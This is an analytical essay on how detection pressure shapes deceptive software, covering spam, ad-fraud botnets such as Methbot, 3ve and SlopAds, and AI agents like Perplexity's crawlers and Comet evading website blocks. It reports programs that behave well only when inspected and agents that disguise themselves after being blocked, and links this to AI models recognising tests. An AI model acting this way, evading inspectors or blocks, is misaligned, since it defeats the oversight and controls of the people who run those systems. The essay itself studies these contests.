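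Merchants labelled close to 90% of drug payments correctly before Visa's new rules named the categories for drug sales. By mid-2012 they were mislabelling nearly 70%, for example as cosmetics or groceries. One seller of counterfeit software took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. This mimicry of legitimate trade appeared when Visa began to look for the correct label. It was risky, because a bank that noticed could close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

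Merchants tried to identify the test buyers too. Some telephoned new customers to check their details, or asked for a scan of a driving licence or prescription. Others rejected internet addresses and types of card they associated with investigators. A few accepted only existing customers. The researchers had to obtain cards from several banks to keep buying, and they acknowledge that some of their orders may have failed because merchants recognised them. Some of the orders that failed after complaints may therefore reflect better screening rather than closed businesses.

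A shop that sells counterfeit drugs to ordinary customers and turns away suspected investigators is behaving conditionally, but this is the behaviour of a business whose managers chose it. Screening customers also lost sales, a disadvantage that Ofria's self-copying programs never faced. Real customers don't like sending identification to a counterfeiter, and when one drug programme demanded photo identification, an affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were being completed.

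Other merchants stopped selling the products that inspectors were looking for. Two software programmes dropped the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for further complaints, and several pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, sildenafil. The switch to sildenafil may have reduced sales, since many customers wouldn't recognise the name.

### Scams that advertise themselves

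In some frauds, a more convincing message may even reduce profits. A familiar example is an email that offers a share of a hidden fortune if the recipient first pays some fees. Nigerian scams of this type are well known, yet many scammers still say they are from Nigeria. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that this helps them by discouraging replies from people who would never pay.

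In this argument, the scammer is a detector who makes errors. Someone who replies and eventually pays is a true positive, while someone who replies, takes up hours of the scammer's time and then becomes suspicious is a false positive. Non-victims vastly outnumber victims, so even a small rate of false positives can ruin the business. According to Now I Know's *Why Do Nigerian Email Scammers Still Claim to Be From Nigeria?*, which quotes the paper, the email's main purpose is to "repel the non-viable ones".

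Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, 100 of whom would eventually pay him $2,000 each. A plausible letter gets replies from 60 of the people who would pay and 10,000 who wouldn't. An absurd letter gets replies from 30 who would pay and 100 who wouldn't.

| Letter | Replies | Payments | Profit if each reply takes $20 of work | Profit if each takes $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,060 | $120,000 | −$81,200 | +$109,940 |
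| Absurd | 130 | $60,000 | +$57,400 | +$59,870 |

If each reply costs $20 in work, the absurd letter is profitable even though it loses half of the victims. The plausible letter becomes the better choice once that cost falls below about $6.

The argument depends on the assumption that, as StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) puts it, dealing with the people who respond is the largest cost. That is reasonable for a fraud that needs weeks of correspondence, but wrong for Storm's pharmacy. Only 28 of its 10,522 visits led to an attempt to buy. A website handled the rest at almost no cost to the operators, so a pharmacy spammer has no reason to discourage people who are only curious.

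The letter must also put off sceptics more than it puts off victims. If gullible people were as suspicious of Nigeria as sceptics are, the absurd letter would only reduce the number of replies.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley has no data on which letters succeed. New scammers with little money may be copying a cheap format that used to work. Most of their letters may fail, while a smaller number of plausible ones bring in most of the money. In that case, absurd letters are common because they are easy to send, and their absurdity has no function.

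Both explanations fit the letters in people's inboxes. To choose between them, a researcher would need to compare the profits from each kind of letter, or see what scammers do when replies take less work to answer. If Herley is right, they would start to write more plausible letters. Scammers who were only copying an old format would keep using it until somebody introduced a new one.

Even if Herley is right, the pressure against mimicry comes from human readers, not filters. A scammer might still want to hide the word "Nigeria" from a filter, as long as the recipient could read it.

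### Spam as overfishing

*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that better spam filters can make spammers better off. It objects to treating spam as an ordinary arms race like the Cold War, in which one side could hope to exhaust the other by spending more.

The article compares spammers to fishermen. Recipients have limited attention, and every spam that reaches an inbox uses some of it up. The sender keeps any profit, but all spammers suffer from the clutter. More spammers therefore join in until the average one makes no profit, as boats keep joining an unregulated fishery. A filter removes most of the clutter, so a message that gets through is more likely to be read. The models the article cites predict that this will attract more spam in total.

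That should depend on how good the filter is. Suppose spammers send someone 100 messages a day. With no filter, he reads only 5 because the clutter discourages him. In an emptier inbox, he would read up to 10.

| Filter | Messages that reach the inbox | Messages read | Share of sent spam that he reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Moderate | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Strong | 1 | 1 | 1% |

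The moderate filter doubles the return on sending and so attracts more spam, as the article predicts. The strong filter cuts the return to a fifth of its level without a filter. Gmail, which let through 7 in 100,000 of Storm's pharmacy messages, was surely closer to the strong filter. The prediction is more plausible for the cruder filters of earlier years, or for mail systems that never installed good ones.

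As evidence, the article cites the growth in spam, including a December 2006 *New York Times* headline reporting that it had doubled. But spam would also grow in an ordinary arms race. If a filter blocks nine messages in ten, a spammer must send ten times as many to deliver the same number, and Kanich and colleagues give this as a reason for the huge volume of spam. A better test would be whether delivered messages earned more after filters improved, but neither source measures this.

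The two descriptions are compatible, because one concerns a spammer's contest with filters and the other his competition with other spammers. But the fishery comparison changes what we should expect spammers to value, because a fisherman profits from knowing where others haven't fished. The article stresses information such as which addresses are real and which messages get through. Storm's workers collected this information by reporting, after each batch, every address that had accepted a message.

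The authors therefore want to spoil the information. Mail providers could set up many automated accounts that accept spam and even reply to it, realistically enough to fool spammers. The defenders would then be the ones imitating real users, while spammers would waste money on fake customers and have to learn to recognise them.

### What language models make cheaper

Language models change the economics of some kinds of spam much more than others. If Storm's sales had tripled, as clicks nearly did in the 2026 experiment on personalised phishing, its earnings would have risen from about $4 to $12 per million messages. If the search and the writing cost one cent per person, a million messages would cost $10,000, so selling pills that way would lose money. A fraud that takes $2,000 from each victim would need only five victims per million messages to cover that cost.

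For cheap goods, it makes more sense to have a model reword one message and send each version to thousands of people. The reworded messages that Hao and colleagues found fit this. But they also found that models wrote a much larger share of ordinary spam than of business email compromise, where a single success can be worth far more, which doesn't fit a simple rule that models spread first where each victim is worth most. One possible reason is that business email compromise messages are often short and already written for a particular person, so a model saves the fraudster little work.

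A model may save scammers more by answering replies than by writing the first message. In the example of the absurd and plausible letters, the plausible letter paid better only if answering a reply cost less than about $6, and a model that can hold a conversation could bring the cost well below that. Scammers who used one would no longer need an absurd letter to drive sceptics away, and could send everyone a plausible one. The model would also do more of the deceiving than a mailing program does, because it would have to adjust the story to each victim's doubts instead of sending everyone the same lie.

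## Ad fraud: imitating people and recognising inspectors

Disguise should help an ad fraudster more than it helps a spammer, because a fake visit doesn't have to sell anything. The fraudster's software also has to imitate a person itself, by moving a cursor or playing a video. Ad fraud is therefore a likely place to find deceptive programs, if commercial contests produce them at all.

### How a fake view earns money

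Publishers sell most online advertising through automated auctions. *The Hunt for 3ve* (Google and White Ops, 2018) describes how these work. When someone opens a web page, a company acting for the publisher offers the ad space for sale. Companies acting for advertisers bid on it, and the winner's ad appears, all within milliseconds. The offer may pass through several auctions before it reaches an advertiser.

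A fraudster can fake the visitor, the website or both. To fake the website, he offers ad space that he claims is on a well-known newspaper's website but is really on a nearly empty page on his own server. He can also sell fake visitors to publishers who want more traffic and don't know where it comes from.

Companies between the advertiser and the seller usually take a share of each sale, whether or not a person sees the ad. Suppose an advertiser pays $13 for a thousand views, and an exchange keeps $2 and passes $11 to the seller. If the views are fake, how much the exchange makes or loses depends on when it finds out.

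| What the exchange does | Result for the exchange |
|---|---|
| Never notices | +$2 |
| Blocks the views before the auction | $0 |
| Notices after paying the seller, and refunds the advertiser in full | −$11 |

The exchange does best if it never notices the fraud and worst if it notices late. Fortune (2016) wrote of the industry's layers of middlemen that "there is little incentive to stop" the fraud. MediaPost's opinion column *Will We Permit Malicious Bots To Roam The Agentic Ad Ecosystem?* (2026) still questioned whether the industry wanted to remove bad bots.

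But exchanges also have a reputational reason to catch fraud, because advertisers may leave an exchange they don't trust. Adegbola (2026) reports in *Google Ads launches Invalid Traffic Overview Card* that Google began showing advertisers in November 2026 how much money its fraud detection had saved them. That gives Google a reason to catch fraud and be seen doing so. But the figure only covers fraud that Google caught, so a detector that stops many obvious bots and misses the subtle ones would still look good.

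### Methbot

In December 2016 White Ops, a detection firm now called HUMAN, announced that it had found a large fraud operation, which it named Methbot. A jury later convicted its operator, Aleksandr Zhukov. *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2021) describes how it worked. From September 2014 to December 2016, Zhukov ran what looked like an advertising network, which other networks paid to place ads on websites. He rented more than 2,000 servers in data centres and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages, while claiming that the pages belonged to more than 6,000 real publishers.

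To imitate people, the software reported that it had a screen, a mouse and an ordinary browser. It clicked a random number of times, scrolled, stopped videos halfway, accepted cookies and appeared to be signed in to social networks. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them falsely so that the servers seemed to be computers in American homes.

All this took money and work. In slides from a 2017 conference talk, posted on rya.nc, the speaker said that building a custom browser that passes detection firms' checks takes a lot of development and maintenance. Until Methbot appeared, the speaker had not expected anyone to do it. White Ops estimated that the addresses alone had cost $4 million.

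Shaw, who ran the fraud laboratory at the rival detection firm Integral Ad Science (IAS), called Methbot "low tech". He wrote that IAS had already been detecting its traffic, which made up less than 0.03% of the ad views the firm measured. Methbot also interfered with the code that checks whether an ad is visible, but this backfired, since IAS recorded none of its ads as visible. Shaw had a commercial reason to say that Methbot had not fooled IAS. Advertisers still paid for the fake views, so either the disguise passed somebody's checks or nobody checked those views.

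Estimates of how much advertisers paid differ widely. According to Krebs on Security, White Ops estimated Methbot's revenue at $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day by multiplying the number of video ads it could load by an average price of $13 per thousand. That range implies 200 million to 400 million ads a day. AdExchanger's *White Ops Blows The Lid Off A $1 Billion-Plus Russian Botnet* put the annual total at more than $1 billion. The prosecutors' figure for the entire scheme was just over $7 million, less than three days' revenue at White Ops' lower estimate.

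Shaw's explanation is more convincing than Methbot's late growth. Most ad space offered at auction goes unsold, especially the low-quality space that bots tend to visit, and IAS saw far more offers from Methbot than purchases. Methbot was small for most of its life, and AdExchanger reports that its volume increased significantly only in October 2016, but two months at $2.6 million a day would still come to about $158 million. The prosecutors' other figures also fit the smaller total. Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds and made more than $4.8 million, which implies total proceeds of about $6.4 million.

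If that is right, and White Ops' estimate for the addresses is roughly correct, much of the income was spent on disguise. Methbot shows that a fraudster will build an elaborate imitation of a person, but it is weaker evidence that doing so was especially profitable.

### 3ve

Google and White Ops came across a second operation while measuring the effects of Methbot. They called it 3ve, pronounced "Eve", because it had three parts. It began as an ordinary small bot operation and by 2017 was offering billions of fake ad views a day. Two of its parts ran on servers in data centres. The third ran on up to 700,000 infected home and office computers at a time, opening browser windows that the owners could not see.

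The software on the infected computers hid from both the advertising industry's detectors and the computers' owners. It scrolled and moved the mouse in a simplified human manner, and it visited real websites between fake ones, which gave it the browsing history of an ordinary user. It sometimes stopped White Ops' detection code from loading. It also blocked other people's cryptocurrency-mining programs, because these might have alerted the owners by making their computers hot or slow.

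3ve is the best-documented case of ad-fraud software changing under pressure from detectors. Google and White Ops noticed that its code changed quickly after each spike in activity, and they compare its operators to a professional software company that can test several versions against each other. The bots in the first data-centre operation posed as desktop browsers at first, then increasingly as phones.

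The operators also changed how they used stolen internet addresses. At first they took over addresses from networks that had gone out of use. After detectors began to block these, the operators started to impersonate networks that were still in use, so that blocking them would also block legitimate traffic. This made the disguise safer because a mistake would do the detector more harm, just as a hoverfly is safer when it copies a more dangerous wasp.

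The investigators also concealed their work. They watched 3ve for months while making sure its operators thought nobody had noticed, because an ordinary block would only have prompted the operators to change their methods again.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, announcing charges in *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* (2018), put the losses from one of 3ve's schemes at more than $29 million between December 2015 and October 2018. White Ops gave no estimate of its own this time. It warned in *How to Request 3ve IPs* (2018) that any later estimate would have "significant inaccuracies", partly because people were using the infected computers at the same time as the bots. The method used for Methbot would have given an absurd result. At least 3 billion offers a day at $13 per thousand comes to at least $39 million a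 day, more than the prosecutors' figure for nearly three years, although that figure covers only part of 3ve.

| Operation | Investigators | Prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Methbot | $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day | Over $7 million in total |
| 3ve | 3 billion to 12 billion or more offers a day at its peak, with no revenue estimate | Over $29 million for one scheme |

### Websites that recognise inspectors

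Methbot's bots were designed to look human to everyone. Other fraudulent software checks whether it is being inspected and behaves well only when it is. This conditional behaviour needs its own explanation, because a program that imitates people perfectly doesn't need to detect tests.

Search engines and ad networks use *crawlers*, programs that visit web pages and check them for scams. A website that practises *cloaking* shows crawlers a harmless page and shows other visitors something else, such as a shop selling counterfeit handbags. The best measurement of how common this is comes from *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), by Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Google.

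The researchers bought ten cloaking programs from underground forums, at prices from $167 to $13,188, and took them apart to see what the programs checked. Then they built a system that visited each web address while posing as 11 different visitors, including Google's crawler, a desktop computer and a phone, and compared the results. A difference doesn't prove cloaking, since legitimate sites also change their layout for phones or their language for different countries, so the researchers trained a classifier on 94,946 addresses whose status they already knew. It was right 95.5% of the time, wrongly flagged 0.9% of legitimate sites and missed 18% of the sites labelled as cloaking.

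Invernizzi and colleagues applied their classifier to 135,577 search results and ads for products that attract fraud, such as luxury goods and weight-loss supplements. It flagged 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the ads as cloaked. If it made errors at the same rates as in testing, the true shares were about 13% and 5%. They would be much lower for ordinary searches. Earlier research cited in the paper found cloaking in 2.2% of searches on trending topics, but in 61% of the results of one search for Viagra from Canada.

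Most of the checks were crude. In about half of the cloaked ads, what a visitor saw depended on whether the browser could run JavaScript, the programming language of most interactive web pages. Simple crawlers don't run it. Researchers had already published much subtler ways to identify a browser, but developers of cloaking programs had not adopted them. Invernizzi and colleagues argue that "without external pressure" these developers had no reason to. The simple checks still worked, and that was what customers were paying for.

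Knowledge about inspectors did accumulate in this market. The programs had come to use much the same signals, probably because their developers copied each other. Three of them used the same subscription list of crawlers' addresses, which its owner updated twice a day. Subscribers could report their own visitors to help spot new crawlers, so one site's encounter with an inspector could protect the others. The list was far from perfect, though, and never identified the researchers' own visits.

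### Apps that commit fraud only for some users

3ve's software made similar checks. It looked for signs of security tools before starting, so nothing happened when Google and White Ops first tried to run it on their own computers. Part of it also sent a description of the computer to a central server, which let it continue only if the machine looked like an ordinary one in the United States. According to the prosecutors, the operators also checked whether security firms had flagged particular infected computers.

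In September 2025 HUMAN described a more selective scheme. In *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, Abel, Kaye and colleagues (2025) found 224 Android apps with more than 38 million downloads in total from Google's app store. They named the operation SlopAds, partly because the apps looked mass-produced. At its peak it generated 2.3 billion offers of ad space a day.

Each app first checked how it had reached the phone. If the user had found it in the store, it worked as described and did nothing else. If the user had come through one of the operators' ads, it downloaded a hidden fraud module. The module then checked for signs that an analyst was examining it. If it found none, it opened invisible browser windows and clicked on ads on websites the operators owned.

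An app-store reviewer or security researcher would normally download an app directly, so would see only the harmless version. The operators told the two kinds of user apart with a commercial service that advertisers use to trace installations to ads. They paid to attract the users they exploited and gave up the fraud income from everyone else. Abel and colleagues do not say what share of the 38 million downloads came from those other users.

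Whether this sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how often inspectors check the app. Suppose a fraudulent app earns $100 a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that it stops earning for reasons unrelated to inspection. If it always commits fraud, the first inspection ends its earnings. A conditional version that commits fraud for only 60% of its users earns $60 a day, but it commits no fraud in nine inspections out of ten.

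| Chance of an inspection each day | Average lifetime earnings if always fraudulent | Average lifetime earnings if conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| 0.8% | $5,556 | $5,556 |
| 10% | $909 | $3,000 |

The conditional app earns less than the other app when there are no inspections, because it wastes users, but more than three times as much when inspections are frequent. Operators who copy whatever lasts will therefore end up with conditional apps. Repeated inspections also give operators more chances to learn what an inspector looks like, as the subscribers to the cloaking list did. If inspectors varied their visits enough that the app recognised only a third of them, it would earn about $780 at the 10% rate and lose its advantage.

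Inspectors can also monitor a program where behaving well would defeat its purpose. HUMAN found SlopAds through odd patterns in its data on ad traffic. The apps had to generate that traffic to earn money. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed a similar check for websites, in which users' browsers would send the search engine a summary of what they received, and the search engine would compare it with what its crawler saw. A site could not hide its real content from users without losing them as customers. The proposal raises privacy problems and is vulnerable to false reports. Ofria's final fix for his self-copying programs used the same principle.

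Unlike a disguised spam message, the programs in SlopAds and 3ve change their own behaviour according to a check. But a person wrote that check, choosing it because it would mislead inspectors, and the program applies it as a fixed rule. This puts the program no higher than the opossum on Smith and colleagues' scale. AI models that recognise tests differ because nobody writes the check for them.

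### Bots that barely hide

A good deal of automated traffic gets through without any of this effort. The third part of 3ve used data-centre addresses, which detectors treat as far more suspicious than home addresses. Google and White Ops write that it was easier to detect but more efficient, because data centres have much more bandwidth than infected home computers, and the operators could move to a new data centre when the old one was blocked.

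In March 2025 the research firm Adalytics reported that advertising companies had for years served ads to bots that openly declared themselves as bots. The firm examined more than 1,000 terabytes of traffic from 2019 to 2025, concentrating on three known types of bot, according to MediaCat's *Bots are getting through, claims Adalytics report*. AdExchanger's *Adalytics* reports that some of these bots were on the industry's own published lists. Many of the advertisers were paying IAS, DoubleVerify or similar firms to keep their ads away from bots. PPC Land adds that in some cases a detection firm correctly identified the visitor as a bot and the ad appeared anyway. Better detection would not have helped in those cases, because nobody acted on the result.

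DoubleVerify's *Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report* calls the findings inaccurate and misleading, and objects in particular to the suggestion that advertisers were billed for these ads. Both companies sell services to advertisers, so both have a stake in the dispute. Billing matters here because if advertisers paid for these ads, a fraudster could have earned money without disguising the bots. If declared bots were removed before billing, a fraudster still needed to look human to get paid, even though an undisguised bot could load the ad.

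DataDome published similar figures in 2026. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of 21,491 websites let in all ten of the company's automated test visitors. DataDome sells bot protection, so it benefits if website owners find this alarming. The test also measured access to websites, not payment for ads, and a site that earns money from every ad view has less reason to turn bots away.

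### Arrests, lists of sellers and new channels

Defenders have also fought ad fraud in ways that don't depend on telling bots from people. AdExchanger's *Why The DOJ Finally Cracked Down On Ad Fraud* reports that before 2018, fraudsters whose scheme was exposed usually started another. The 3ve investigators waited until they could combine arrests with a technical shutdown, and offers of ad space from the infected computers fell almost to zero within 18 hours. Zhukov went to prison for ten years.

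An arrest shuts down a fraud business however good its software is, so arrests may select for criminals who are hard to reach more than for bots that are hard to detect. When prosecutors announced the charges, three of the eight defendants were in custody, after arrests in Malaysia, Bulgaria and Estonia, and the other five were at large. Google and White Ops expected the prosecutions to discourage others but had not measured this effect, and operations as large as SlopAds have appeared since.

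Publishers can counter fake websites with a file called *ads.txt*, a public list of the companies allowed to sell their ad space. Buyers can then refuse offers from anyone else. In early 2018, 80.3% of 3ve's offers came from sellers who were not on the relevant list, so buyers who enforced the lists would have blocked those offers without examining mouse movements. The list is easy for an honest publisher to post while being hard for an impostor to get onto, and the cryptographic signatures that mail providers can require have a similar advantage.

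But a fraudster can respond by using his own sites instead of impersonating another publisher. SlopAds sent its hidden browsers to game and news sites that its operators owned, and a site's owner can presumably authorise any seller he likes. The fake visitors still have to pass as people, though.

Fraud can also move to places where detectors see less. 3ve's shift from desktops to phones may be an example. KampaignLab's *Ad Fraud and Made-for-Advertising Sites* (2026), a marketing blog post and therefore weak evidence, reports that audited advertisers reduced the share of their spending that went to low-quality sites built only to show ads from 15% to under 1%, while fraud moved to internet-connected televisions. If a television gives a detector less behaviour to examine, a cruder imitation of a person will work. Pressure on one channel would then have moved the fraud to another, and might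 even have made the software simpler.

### AI in ad fraud in 2026

Most recent figures on AI in ad fraud come from companies that sell protection against it. One of them, ADEX, reported in a press release that AI was involved in 52% of the ad-fraud schemes it detected (Sultan, 2026). "Involved" could cover anything from a machine-written web page to a bot that a model controls. ADEX also says that AI makes familiar scams cheaper and harder to detect. The claim about cost fits what happened with spam, where language models reduced the work of writing without changing the scam.

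The firms' estimates of the total are hard to compare. Spider Labs' *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026) gives a fraud rate of 5.58% and reports a surge in bots that mimic humans. The detection firm Fraud0, cited in iBusiness' *Jeder fünfte Websitebesuch ungültig* (2026), considers about 21% of website traffic invalid. Both figures could be correct, because the first is a rate of ad fraud and the second is a share of all website visits. Neither is a good measure of whether fraud has become more deceptive, and lawful AI agents that pass as human visitors can inflate such counts.

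A more direct hint comes from SlopAds. Abel and colleagues found several AI services on the operators' server and saw the operators training an AI tool there, but they don't say what it was for. If the tool was being trained to produce visits that detectors accept, the contest would have shaped a model's weights, though only those of a small model the fraudsters controlled. The tool might equally have been for making pictures for the next batch of apps.

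### Only the caught schemes

All the detailed accounts of ad fraud describe schemes that were caught, and most come from firms that sell detection. Santos (2025), of the detection firm HUMAN, writes in *SlopAds' Highly Obfuscated Android Malware Scheme Makes a Mess of the Internet* that fraudsters are "being forced to get increasingly sophisticated". This is the hypothesis that contests with detectors favour disguise, and HUMAN earns more if its customers believe it.

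Published cases could understate or overstate how sophisticated ad fraud is. The best-disguised schemes may be missing because nobody has found them. But a firm has little reason to publish a long report on a plain bot on a rented server, so the published cases are probably more elaborate than most of what it catches. Published cases could also grow more elaborate over the years even if typical fraud did not. If the number of schemes doubles and the mixture stays the same, the year's most ingenious scheme will tend to be more ingenious than before, because there are more to choose from.

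A fairer test would trace a random sample of paid ad views to whoever or whatever loaded them, and repeat this every few years with the same method. The sample would have to include views that every detector had classified as human, which are the hardest to check. The test would also need the cooperation of ad exchanges, some of which have been earning a share of the revenue from those views.

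## AI agents and websites that try to keep bots out

An ad-fraud bot has to hide because advertisers don't knowingly pay for bot visits. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model decides the steps of a task, such as which pages to open and what to click, and carries them out for a customer. It often doesn't have to hide. If someone asks an agent to buy batteries, the shop gets a real order from a person who will pay for it.

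Some websites want to keep AI agents out, which gives lawful companies a reason to evade detectors. These companies' products are also closer to frontier AI than a spammer's mailing program is, because the software that evades the detector contains a language model that a developer may still be training.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

A website can publish a file called *robots.txt* that lists the pages bots should leave alone, but nothing forces a bot to obey it. Browsers and bots send a line of text called a *user-agent string* with every request to name the software, but whoever writes the software can put any name in it. To keep out a bot whose operator ignores robots.txt, the site needs a filter that rejects requests by name, network address or behaviour.

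In August 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for millions of sites, accused Perplexity of disguising some of its crawlers. Perplexity runs an AI service that answers questions by reading web pages. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues report that Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity's answers still drew on their pages after they had barred it in robots.txt and blocked its two declared crawlers by name.

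To test whether Perplexity was evading blocks on its crawlers, Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It barred all bots in robots.txt and added filter rules against Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the sites, its answers included details of their content. Cloudflare found that after it blocked the declared crawler, more requests arrived from software that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from changing addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Across tens of thousands of domains, Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this undeclared crawler and 20 to 25 million to the declared one.

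When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared crawler too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer, which suggests that the disguised visits had supplied the details. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped after reading robots.txt. It also stopped when Cloudflare removed the ban from robots.txt and showed a block page instead.

A Perplexity spokesperson told TechCrunch that the bots were not the company's and called Cloudflare's post a sales pitch. The next day, Perplexity's *Agents or Bots* (2025) distinguished traditional bots, which index sites systematically, from assistants that fetch a page when a user asks about it. Perplexity also blamed the behaviour on an outside service it occasionally used. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* says that Perplexity reframed the main accusation without disputing it, but Perplexity did dispute part of it by blaming another company.

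Cloudflare's test is compatible with some of this defence. Cloudflare staff named the new sites in their questions, so the visits may well have been responses to a user, and the test does not show that Perplexity finds and crawls hidden sites by itself. But responding to a user doesn't explain why the visitor would identify itself as Chrome after a block. ChatGPT also fetches pages for users, and it did so under its own name.

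Cloudflare sells bot protection and had recently launched tools for controlling AI crawlers, so the story was good for its business. Its daily totals depend on its own method of recognising the undeclared crawler, for which it published no error rate. Cloudflare also reports that its filter scored all the undeclared traffic it observed as automated, but that count would miss any traffic disguised well enough to escape notice.

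### Amazon and the Comet browser

Perplexity also makes a browser called Comet, with an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, where a model works out the next step. The servers send back instructions, and the browser on the user's computer does the clicking. Amazon therefore receives requests from a customer's home connection, under that customer's login.

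On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer gave the company's version of events in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). In November 2024, Perplexity had agreed to stop using agents in Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent in the store, identifying itself as Google Chrome, and asked Perplexity to identify it properly. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that evaded the block. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging under federal and California computer-crime laws that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer".

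SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Perplexity's main defence, that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users. On this view, the agent acts for the customer, and a shop has no more right to know about it than about a friend who helps with the shopping. Perplexity also accused Amazon of wanting customers to keep seeing its ads.

Comet's use of the name "Chrome" is weaker evidence of deception than it looks. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that websites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers include each other's names in the string that identifies their browser. Chrome's string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's string. Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) adds that Comet runs on the customer's own computer, so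 its requests come from a home IP address. Much of Comet's resemblance to a human shopper would therefore exist even if Amazon had no detector.

Two other details suggest that Perplexity did want to avoid detection. If Amazon's account is accurate, Perplexity put out the new release within a day of the block. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity also declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

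A federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, though she thought it a close question. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. On 4 August it cancelled the injunction. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's and that the hacking law concerns access by a person, so "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers".

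Amazon argued that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the user could not be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer, and Amazon would probably object just as much. The two companies also disagreed about what the Assistant resembles, a question the judges did not settle. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity compared it to Safari filling in an address at checkout, and that Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper.

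The appeals court ruled only on "access" under the computer-crime laws. It did not decide whether disguising an agent is acceptable, and Amazon can still sue over a breach of contract or other wrongs. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court turned down Amazon's request to reconsider. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. By then Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained, among other things, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing.

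The August ruling may unintentionally give companies a legal reason to build agents that look human, even if they have no interest in evading detectors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. A company that takes this advice will run its agent through the customer's browser and home connection, where its traffic is harder to tell from a person's than if it came from a data centre.

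### How often detectors catch agents

In DataDome's June 2026 test of 21,491 popular websites, about two-thirds let in all ten of its automated visitors. The test covered only homepages, which many owners let bots load while putting their defences around logins and payments. It therefore doesn't measure how many sites try to stop agents and fail.

Rijo also reports DataDome's figures from the 75,000 or more sites that pay for its protection. Requests from AI tools to login pages rose more than eightfold between January and June 2026. AI agents, agentic browsers and AI crawlers together made up 1.25% of all requests over the year to June, compared with 15.4% for what DataDome classes as bad bots. Nobody outside the company has audited these numbers. Sites that buy protection may also attract more bots than other sites, and DataDome would count an agent that passed as a person as human.

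A more direct test is less well documented. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, describes a detector launched in October by Resemble AI, which sells software for recognising AI. The detector judges visitors by behaviour such as cursor movements and typing rhythm. Resemble AI tested it on agents built to hide their automation and reported that it caught at least 98.8% of them, while six popular rival products caught between 3.1% and 14.8%.

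Resemble AI named the six tools but did not publish the number of visits, the list of agents, or how often its detector mistakes people for agents. That error rate matters because a detector that flagged every visitor would catch 100% of agents. If 100 of a shop's 10,000 visitors are disguised agents, a detector that catches 99 of them but also flags 2% of the people will stop 198 customers, twice as many as agents. If Resemble AI picked agents that were known to get past ordinary tools, the low scores for those tools would be unsurprising.

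The results may still be roughly right for agents of this kind. TollBit (2025), which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, describes firms that rent out cloud browsers for other companies' agents to control. Visits from these browsers look like those of an ordinary person using Chromium. Cloudflare's test doesn't contradict this, because Cloudflare was catching a crawler that fetched millions of pages a day, which is much easier to notice than one agent buying batteries.

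### Agents that sign their requests

If agents identified themselves in a way that impostors could not copy, websites would not need to guess who was visiting. A user-agent string doesn't do this, because any scraper can put ChatGPT's name in it. A published list of network addresses is harder to fake, but it doesn't work for an agent like Comet that uses its customers' home connections.

A cryptographic signature can identify an agent whatever address it connects from. In a proposed standard called *Web Bot Auth*, the company running an agent creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature from details such as the site's name and the time. The website looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and an expiry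 time limits how long a copied one can be used. Corral and colleagues report that ChatGPT's agent was already signing requests this way in 2025.

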